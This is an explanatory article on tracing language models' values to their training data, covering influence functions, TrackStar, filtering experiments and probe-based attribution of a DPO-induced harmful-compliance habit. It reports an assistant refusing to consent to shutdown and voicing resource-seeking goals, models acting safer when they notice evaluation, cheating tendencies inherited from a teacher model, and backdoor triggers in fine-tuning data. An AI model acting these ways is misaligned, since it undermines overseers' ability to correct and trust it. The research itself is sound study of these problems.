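# Attributing a language model's values to parts of its training data

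## What it means to trace a model's values to its training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples caused a machine-learning model to behave as it does. A large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, learns first from billions of web pages and other documents, then from a few million examples of how an assistant should answer. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) defines the task as measuring the influence of each "training entity" on a model's behaviour. The entity is usually a single example but can be as small as a word or as large as a whole dataset.

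Training data attribution is commonly used to trace facts, but values are harder to trace. A fact is usually stated in a sentence that one can find, while it is much less clear where to look for the origin of a habit of flattering users or refusing to talk about weapons.

### The stages of training

OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the stages of training well because the institute has published the data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

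Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. Each training example is a document, such as a web page, an academic paper or a file of code. At each point in the document, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. OLMo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, which for OLMo 3 is 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and questions with answers. Some midtraining examples already look like a user's request and an assistant's reply.

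Post-training then turns the resulting model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt and a response to imitate. The chat version of OLMo 3 was trained on about 2.15 million of these examples, including about 110,000 from safety datasets.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the difference between them. When the OLMo team trained an intermediate model to imitate a set of responses from another model, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The score rose to 72.9 when they instead paired the same responses with worse ones and trained the model with DPO. Tracing a value to DPO data therefore requires comparing the chosen and rejected responses, since neither may be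 remarkable on its own.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, where each example consists of only a prompt and a way to score responses. The model writes several responses, a program or another model scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A program can check a sum or run code, while for open-ended chat OLMo 3 used a second language model to give a score between 0 and 1. The model writes much of the text it learns from at this stage, so that text does not exist until training is under way.

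Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, which makes it harder to attribute a value to any single stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. The stages before the last normally use data balanced between the two groups whose preferences are being studied, so that if the final model leans toward one group, the lean is more likely to come from the last stage.

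### What researchers measure

Much of this literature takes its working definition from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which defines a value as any normative consideration (one about what is good, right or worth pursuing) that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. The researchers took 700,000 conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer Anthropic, kept the 308,210 that called for judgement, and had a Claude model label the values expressed in them. This produced a list of 3,307 values. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each found in a little under a quarter of the conversations, so the definition includes much that few people would call a moral commitment.

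Other studies use the same definition but measure values differently. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of OLMo 3, uses questions that each contain an implicit choice between two values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the probability that a model takes a supportive stance on a topic during post-training.

All of these measure expressed values, and the results are best treated only as evidence about the model, because they depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the order in which 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with the order implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two orders was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When models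 could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to around zero or below. *STONIC* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which the model GLM-4.7 rated one response to a situation highest, picked a different one when it had to choose, and wrote about a third consideration when left to answer freely.

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed the test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute which found that newer open models more often remark that they are under evaluation, and that this inflates their measured safety. A test can also measure something simpler than its name suggests. For some values tested in *Where do LLM values come from*, most of the model answers that count as strongly favouring the value are refusals.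 How often these answers are refusals largely predicts where many models rank a value. Claude models tend to rank the refusal-heavy values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tend to rank them low.

Attribution traces a model's score on a particular test to its training data. If the score mostly reflects refusal, the method will find examples that teach refusal, whatever value the score is named after.

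### Resemblance, removal and share

Suppose a chat model tells users that their feelings are valid, no matter what they confess to. One can ask which training examples resemble that behaviour, what would change if the developer removed some examples and retrained the model, or how much of the behaviour is due to one source. People often treat these as the same question, but the answers can differ a lot.

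Resemblance is the easiest to establish, since it only takes a search. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training documents by how similar the model's representations of them are to its representation of the text in question, and explicitly says the list should not be read as causal. That caution is warranted, because *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that plain word matching was better at finding passages that state a fact, while a method that uses gradients (the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters) was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. Some of the influential passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced expectations about names or common relations.

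*LoRIF* (2026) found a similar split on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The test was to train the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measure whether the answer became more likely. Similarity search retrieved text that looked plausible but raised the answer's likelihood less than the examples from gradient methods did. The split is probably wider for values, because the training data has no equivalent of the sentence that states a fact.

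Whether removing data would change a model's values is a causal question. The direct way to answer it is to retrain without the suspect data and compare the result with a model retrained without the same amount of random data. This is too expensive to do for a whole model. The OLMo team put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about $2.75 million. Researchers instead either estimate the effect, for instance with influence functions, which approximate it from gradients, or repeat only a fine-tuning stage, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to selected parameter matrices, each correction being the product of two much thinner matrices. The resulting "adapter" has far fewer numbers to train than the full model and can be added to the model or removed. *Graft organisms*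 is a collection of such adapters, each of which learns a value or quirk on a version of OLMo 3 from one stage of training and is meant to be added to the finished chat model.

Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering out the data that looked responsible often changed little. A ranked list of influential examples can also explain less than it seems to, because some example will top the list for any behaviour. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a version of OLMo 3 that had learned in DPO to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The top-scoring pair in the data favoured complying over refusing, but the bottom-scoring pair favoured refusing, and the scores could not explain why its influence did not prevail.

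A batch's share in producing a value is even harder to define. Suppose either of two batches of data would be enough to make a model flatter its users. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both ends the flattery. Each batch has a removal effect of zero, yet together they account for all of the flattery. Assigning shares requires a rule for dividing joint effects, and different rules can divide them differently.

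### When an earlier model supplies the data

The question of how much each source contributed to a model's values becomes pressing when one source is an earlier model (the predecessor) that helped to train the later one (the successor). Quintin Pope raised this worry in a research agenda from around the time of GPT-4, using the example of a hypothetical model that cleans its successor's training data by deleting whatever it finds "factually implausible". If the model had a slight bias against some group, it would tend to keep hostile texts about that group and delete favourable ones. The successor would then be a little more biased, and the next round of cleaning would be worse.

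A predecessor can come from a different developer. OLMo 3's documentation shows that it learned from many other companies' models, through most of these channels.

The most obvious channel from an earlier model to its successor is generated text. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic make up about 57.5% of OLMo 3's midtraining mix, including mathematical web pages that the Chinese model Qwen3 rewrote. Demonstrations are a more direct channel, since the successor learns to imitate them as its own answers. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses to chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B wrote many of the responses to code prompts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the computing used to generate synthetic data for the OLMo 3 family at about 4.9 million GPU-hours.

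Preference labels and rewards pass on an earlier model's judgement as well as its prose. In many of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, the chosen response comes from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model, so these pairs always favour the large model's way of answering. In other pairs, a GPT model judges the responses. Qwen3 also scores open-ended chat during reinforcement learning.

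A predecessor's influence through data selection is easier to overlook, because the successor may never be trained on any text the predecessor wrote. The OLMo team trained a classifier to rank web pages by quality, and its examples of good text included large sets of chatbot conversations. The pipeline could then repeat the best-ranked pages up to seven times. A page written by a person can therefore appear more often in the training data partly because it reads like chatbot text.

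The remaining channel is public text about the earlier model, such as news stories, complaints, screenshots, and essays on how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats such discussion as a cause of AI behaviour in its own right.

The OLMo team seem to have taken the possibility of inherited values seriously in at least one respect. The reasoning traces they removed included those that reflected "Chinese political values". Such a filter catches what a teacher model says openly. The more troubling question is whether the teacher also passes on anything that nobody could detect by reading the traces. That question is central to *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an article that the research organisation Forethought published in May 2026.

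Forethought uses the term "direct inertia" for when behaviour passes from one model to the next without any deliberate human choice. In the main route it describes, a company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning from the successful attempts, and includes that reasoning in the next model's training data. If the reasoning reflects the old model's habits and goals, the new model may pick them up.

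One objection is that companies keep these data because they lead to right answers, so there is no clear reason to expect them to pass on values too. The examples chosen to display values are a small, well-tracked minority, and the company can replace them when it wants different values.

Forethought replies with evidence from experiments. In one, researchers prompted a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, kept only the attempts in which it didn't cheat, and trained a second model on the reasoning from those attempts, without the prompt. The second model still developed a tendency to cheat. In another, a student model picked up its teacher's preference for a particular target even though a language model that knew the target had filtered the data. In subliminal learning, a related effect, the data need not mention the trait. Forethought also argues from the "persona selection" view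 of training, which holds that teaching a model to give a certain answer also teaches it to be the kind of character who would give it. On this view, a very large number of answers from one predecessor would specify in detail the character that the new model learns to be.

This seems enough to defeat the strong form of the objection, because selecting for success does not remove values that are compatible with success. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since the teacher in the cheating experiment had instructions to look for cheats, and an ordinary model solving ordinary problems may have far less to pass on. Forethought is unsure how much direct inertia matters. It expects that developers can easily train away narrow, noticeable behaviours, but that broad attitudes could be much harder to change.

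A resemblance between two generations of models doesn't show that the predecessor's data caused it. Forethought also describes inertia that comes from human decisions, since companies are slow to rewrite the documents that specify how their models should behave, and users object when a familiar model changes. A successor may therefore resemble its predecessor because the same company trained both to the same specification. To attribute the resemblance to the predecessor's data, one would have to compare the successor with another model trained to the same specification without that data.

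## Influence functions applied to a 52-billion-parameter model

Influence functions are the best-known way to estimate, without retraining, how removing training data would change a model. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was a vision model with 300 million. One behaviour Grosse and colleagues traced was an assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown, which counts as a value under the definition most of this literature uses.

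### From one example to a changed output

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the training example z. For a language model, the loss grows as the model gives lower probability to the tokens that come next. Training searches for the parameters θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. At θ* the gradient of J is zero, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would reduce J further.

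Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best parameters move from θ* to a new point θ(ε). The gradient must be zero there too:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and setting ε to zero, shows how fast the best parameters begin to move:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. The last step goes from the parameters to some output f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

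df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying this by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one more copy of z, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing z.

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient of the example's loss, −∇L(z, θ*), is the direction in which z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts that push for the rest of the data. Where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so the push moves them very little. In a flat direction, the same push moves them a long way. The gradient of the output, ∇f(θ*), measures how much the output depends on each parameter. An example can move some parameters a great deal and still have no influence on the output if the output doesn't depend on those parameters.

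For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might be fitted to nine 0s and one 10, with a loss of ½(x − θ)² on each number x. The best θ is the mean, which is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 1 − 10 = −9. The average loss has a second derivative of 1, so the inverse Hessian is also 1. The output of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is 1 too. The influence of the 10 is therefore 9. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/10, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.9. It actually falls by 1, to 0.

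The formula misses 0.1 because it uses the Hessian, or curvature, of the full dataset. Removing the 10 also removes a tenth of the curvature, and dividing 0.9 by the remaining 0.9 gives the correct change of 1. This error would be negligible for one example in a million, but it grows for whole groups of data. For example, removing five of the 0s moves the mean to 2, while adding up their separate influences predicts 1.5.

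### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. An older method, LiSSA, avoids writing out the matrix by repeatedly correcting an estimate of the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector. But each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, a good answer can take thousands of steps, and the whole procedure must be repeated for every new output.

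Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They first replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This matrix never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant to its diagonal (damping) guarantees that it has an inverse.

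EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, much smaller block of the matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that joins input i to output j is the activation at i times an error signal at j, added up over the tokens. If activations and error signals vary independently, the block splits into two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the error signals vary together. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full block would have 10¹⁶ entries and the two small matrices 10⁸ each. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of the block.

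Activations and error signals are not independent, so EK-FAC adds a correction. It keeps the main directions implied by the two small matrices but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. This step is needed only once per model. After that, each output requires one multiplication by the approximate inverse, and a dot product compares the result with a training example's gradient.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. The approximation also can't represent learning that requires several layers to change together, such as the formation of a new circuit, because the Gauss–Newton Hessian is linear in the way described above.

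### What the formula estimates in practice

The derivation assumed that there is one best setting of the parameters and that training reached it. Large neural networks have many equally good settings, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained small networks. For each of 20 random training examples, they retrained without that example and compared the change in test loss with the formula's prediction. The two agreed well for logistic regression, but their correlation was −0.55 for a small network that classified handwritten digits and 0.09 for ResNet-20, a deeper image network.

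Most of the disagreement came from three sources other than arithmetic errors. A network with many good solutions can reach a different one when it is retrained. If the network had not finished training, further training also changes it in ways unrelated to the missing example. Finally, damping keeps the estimate close to the existing parameters.

Bae and colleagues argue that the formula estimates a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the result of adjusting the trained model to fit one example slightly better or worse, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving its parameters. The formula's correlation with the result of this adjustment was 0.98 for the small digit network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Recent work has largely accepted this account. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula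 as the exact influence for this quantity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original version.

The local question may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues have in mind. It is a weaker substitute for asking what values a model would have had without some of its training data. That model might have developed differently from early in training, whereas the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the local adjustment on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They didn't test how well the adjustment itself predicts the effects of training on different data.

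Another option is to drop the Hessian altogether. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the single trained setting of the parameters with an average over nearby settings. The paper lists about 3 billion model parameters and 50 million tokens among the method's current limits.

### Searching the pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and the output f was the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Many of the completions came from a larger model that had already been fine-tuned as an assistant. The results therefore concern which pretraining text made a response more likely in a model before fine-tuning. They don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant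 gave that response rather than another.

Even if the inverse Hessian takes little compute, the method needs a gradient for every training sequence it considers. Computing these for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and the simplest approach would repeat the work for each query. The team tried two ways to reduce it. The first was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it hides cases in which a model generalises from text with different wording. The second was to compress the query gradients so that many fit in memory, then compute each sequence's gradient once and compare it with all of them. With this method, the team scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most experiments, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

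Some high-scoring sequences looked irrelevant. In many of these, nearly all the influence came from a handful of tokens. The team left such sequences out of most of the examples they show, so the published examples probably look somewhat more sensible than the raw rankings. They say it is unclear whether these scores are errors or real effects.

Influence was concentrated in a small fraction of the training sequences, though single sequences had little effect on their own. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which doubling the score cuts the number of sequences that reach it by a constant factor. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 0.1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would make the completion about 10% more likely. Among the eight queries whose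 distributions the team plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, concludes that the models don't appear to be reciting individual examples. Famous quotations were an exception, since their top sequences always contained the quotation.

If a stated value has the same pattern, no small set of documents is responsible for it, and deleting the hundred most influential ones may change it very little.

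### Small models match words, large models match themes

The clearest trend was that influential text became more abstractly related to the query as the models grew. The table gives examples of highly ranked sequences for five queries, excluding sequences the team thought were spurious.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown | A history of Anglican bishops in America; an article on Israeli coalition politics | A science-fiction scene with the ship's computer Hal; a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert |
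| The assistant plans to make as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | An essay on an AI that might hide its abilities to protect itself |
| The assistant says its goal is to become superintelligent and gain resources | Text about hacking servers for the game Minecraft | An essay on why a machine with a fixed purpose would resist being switched off |
| The assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom" | An article on designing safe objectives for AI agents |
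| The assistant adds up how many clips a girl sold | A legal text about clips in a lift | The solution to a trigonometry problem |

The small model's matches are usually based on shared words. The shutdown answer contains "continue existing", and the article on Israeli politics argues that a government has no right to continue existing. The Minecraft text tells players to survive and defend themselves against hostile players, in nearly the same words as the assistant's answer about its goals. For plain factual questions, however, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the answer.

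To test the trend in a more controlled way, the team took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and measured their influence on the same query translated into Korean and Turkish. Their influence was close to zero for the smallest model and rose steadily with model size. The larger models seem to have learned something from the English text that did not depend on the English words.

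The team also divided influence among the network's layers. On average it was spread evenly, but when they counted only the middle third of the layers, the top sequences tended to be the most abstractly related to the query. When they counted only the upper or lower layers, the top sequences shared words with the query. Earlier studies had often saved time by computing influence on the last layer alone, which would be a poor choice for finding the origin of a value.

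### The effect of word order

The method also had a limitation that surprised the team. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington", the sequences it identified as influential consistently mentioned the office before the name.

To test this, the researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of different ways of stating it. Rewordings kept their influence as long as Pfaff's name came last. When the name came first, influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence then made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The same thing happened with translation from English to Mandarin. One text with each English sentence before its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced this to 0.030,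 not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent what it has already read and its upper layers represent what it is about to predict, so learning in one direction doesn't carry over to the other. They also warn that the experiment tested the formula, not training itself. A model might still learn to connect the two directions through changes that a local approximation misses. A search for the sources of a model's values could therefore miss relevant documents. For example, a story that opens with an AI's refusal and only later explains the request may score low for a query in which the request comes first, even if the model learned from the story.

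### The shutdown answer and other role-playing

In the shutdown query, the user says the experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being turned off. The assistant declines, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was the scene with Hal, who tells the crew that he enjoys working with them and asks why they can't stay. The story of the dying man came second. Among only the sequences that shared words with the query, the top result was a comic dialogue between the organs of someone with chronic illnesses. Only the Hal scene is about an AI, but all three involve a wish to keep going when faced with an ending.

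For the paperclip and superintelligence queries, the most influential training sequences for the largest model were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and many discussed the paperclip thought experiment by name.

Grosse and colleagues think this supports the view that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at a fairly abstract level. The main rival explanation is that the model worked out for itself that survival and resources help with almost any goal. In that case, they argue, they would expect the influential sequences to include text about complex plans, but they found none. They call its absence weak evidence, because a general ability to plan might come from so many examples that none ranks highly.

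The assistant may plausibly have been imitating science fiction, but this explanation is appealing partly because a reader can see the resemblance between Hal and the assistant. Nobody tested it by removing the science fiction and retraining the model. The influence scores are predictions of how a small adjustment to a pretrained model would change the probability of an answer, and that answer came from a different, fine-tuned model.

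### A negative result from fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the formula on fine-tuning, where it is much easier to know in advance which data should matter. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA adapters and compared three versions of the formula with a simple baseline, a similarity search over the model's internal representations. One version leaves out the Hessian, and the other two, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate it.

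The most relevant test used a set of ordinary instructions with 20 harmful examples mixed in. Training on such a mixture raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%, while training on ordinary instructions alone left it below 1%, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. When harmful examples made up half of the data, the formulas ranked one of them first between 82.5% and 95% of the time, depending on the formula and the model. When they made up 20 of 250 examples, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3% for Llama 2 and between 10% and 21.2% for Mistral. The baseline stayed above 95% for both models. For an answer about insider trading, one version of the formula ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential.

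Two other tests gave similar results. With five different backdoor triggers (phrases that switch on harmful behaviour) in the data, the formulas picked an example with the right trigger at most 42.6% of the time for Llama 2, compared with 100% for the baseline. The formulas also did badly at matching test questions about emotions to training examples of the same emotion, but they got at least 94% right on simple arithmetic problems.

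Li and colleagues offer three explanations for these failures. The first is that when the Hessian has far fewer meaningful directions than there are parameters, damping makes its inverse close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix. The formula then reduces to a comparison of gradients, which is consistent with the versions with a Hessian often scoring much like the version without one. This explanation seems likely for LoRA training on a few hundred examples. It may not hold for pretraining, where Grosse and colleagues found that including the curvature brought the estimates closer to the local adjustment they were meant to predict.

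Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The formula's accuracy went up and down as training continued, while the baseline's stayed high.

The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, yet only the harmful data broke its safety training. This is less convincing as an objection to the formula, because two models can move the same distance in different directions. The formula includes the gradient of the output to separate the directions that affect an answer from those that don't.

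Outside the harmful-data test, Li and colleagues mostly assume that the most influential examples are the ones in the same category as the test question, a standard that naturally favours a similarity search. They partly tested causation by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected, and on two of three datasets the baseline's selections gave better models. The experiments are strong evidence against using these versions of the formula to find a small amount of bad fine-tuning data. That is worrying for anyone studying values, since a few examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

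### TrackStar and the full corpus

One likely cause of such failures is that some examples have large gradients regardless of the query. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced TrackStar, a method that deals with this by scaling every gradient to the same length before comparing them. The basic formula that Li and colleagues tested does not include this step.

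TrackStar first corrects each gradient for parameters whose gradients are usually large, then compresses it by random projection from billions of numbers to 65,536. It also gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as the template of the question. The compressed gradients don't depend on the query, so they can be stored in an index and reused for every later search. This let the team, mostly at Google DeepMind, search all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, that an 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on. The index took up 87 terabytes.

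Scaling greatly improved the results. Without it, a passage supporting the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts, and an extra training step on the retrieved passages raised the probability of the right answer by 0.04% on average. With it, the figures rose to 39.3% and 1.95%, and the complete method reached 51.5% and 2.11%. Some results were still odd. For example, the top passage for the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit was an announcement for a podcast about comics and video games.

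TrackStar thus made it possible to search all of the pretraining data instead of a sample, at least for a model of that size. But a single extra training step tests only a local effect, and gives little evidence of what would have happened if the passages had been missing from the start.

### Training with and without a property

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around that missing comparison. The researchers chose a property they could filter out of a corpus, then trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those questions, the removed data as a whole must have made the difference, so they tested whether influence scores could identify that data.

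The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, including reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The others were facts, such as which city is the capital of a country. With the largest training set, filtering out words like "anymore" reduced accuracy on them from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in a Wikipedia corpus, there were only 261 that the full model got right and the filtered model did not.

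Sindlinger and colleagues ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by how much more each one influenced the right answer than a wrong one. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the rest in most settings. The top of the ranking was less reliable:

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that had it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | up to 86% |
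| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction, did best on all four kinds of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without curvature was consistently the worst method, which supports Grosse and colleagues' view that the Hessian is valuable. Plain word matching found reflexives perfectly and matched the best method on word order in questions, but it did worse than influence scores on the other properties.

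Many of the remaining sentences in the top ten were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because of the scaling that helped TrackStar. That scaling gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

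It would be wrong to count all of these as errors, because indirect evidence may well have contributed. But it was not enough by itself, since the filtered model was also trained on it and still got the questions wrong. Someone who read only the top ten for reflexives would therefore find mostly supporting material and could miss the data whose removal changes the answer.

These were small models, and each ran with only one random seed. Sindlinger and colleagues also deliberately picked favourable properties, ones that a filter can recognise and that plausibly depend on particular examples. They expect more difficulty with anything a model learns from the interaction of many examples. Values such as honesty or deference to the user are probably among these harder cases, since no filter for grammar or names will find them.

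Their results do suggest that it is better to measure influence on the difference between two answers. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking had to compare a sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. An assistant's values often show in a similarly small difference, between a flattering reply and a frank one to the same message. Later researchers have therefore replaced the output in the formula, some with a difference between two replies and others with a measure of a whole concept.

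## Tracing one unwanted behaviour to preference pairs and to reinforcement learning rollouts

The difference between two replies can also guide a search without an influence formula. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used this difference to look for the cause of a behaviour that nobody had planted, then retrained the model to check whether they had found the right data.

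Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an older OLMo model. Before DPO, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused unless the user added a formatting instruction. With "(no more than 50 words)" at the end of the request, it complied 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri had noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took 120 such prompts from the dataset as a test set, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge which were harmful. The rise in harmful answers after DPO was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

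### A vector for the behaviour and one for each pair

The method compares activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token. To represent a response, Xiao and Aranguri ran it through the model as it stood just before DPO and averaged one layer's activations over the text. If a(r) is the resulting vector for response r, the method needs only three formulas:

b = the average, over prompts that show the behaviour, of a(reply after DPO) − a(reply before DPO)

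dᵢ = a(chosen response in pair i) − a(rejected response in pair i)

scoreᵢ = (b · dᵢ) / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

The vector b describes how the model's behaviour changed, and dᵢ describes what pair i rewards. The score is the cosine similarity of b and dᵢ, which is near 1 when they point in the same direction and near −1 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting one response from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic.

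To isolate the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that the model answered harmfully only after DPO and only with the instruction attached, and b is the average over these. As a check, they added b to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests that came with formatting instructions, but its answers to harmful requests without them hardly changed. The vector therefore captures the combination of a harmful request and a formatting instruction, not just a general willingness to do harm.

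The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude or sexual comic stories, often with detailed instructions about tone. One asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In each of the top five, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused, while in the bottom five it was the other way round.

### Removing the pairs or reversing them

The preference data contained about 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 with the highest scores, about 8% of the total, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63% compared with training on all the data. Performance on mathematics and following instructions barely changed, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

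They compared the activation method with two other ways of ranking the pairs. The first ranked pairs by the difference in toxicity between the two responses, as rated by GPT-5-mini. The second, LESS, is a gradient method that compares the direction in which each pair pushes the parameters with the direction for 150 examples of the behaviour. Both reduced harmful answers less than the activation method when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but more at the smallest number of removals. The activation method seems better at finding a large set of pairs responsible for the behaviour than at ranking the worst few first.

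It was also much cheaper, scoring the full dataset for about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language-model judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building b. Two versions of the model each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. LESS also had this extra cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not.

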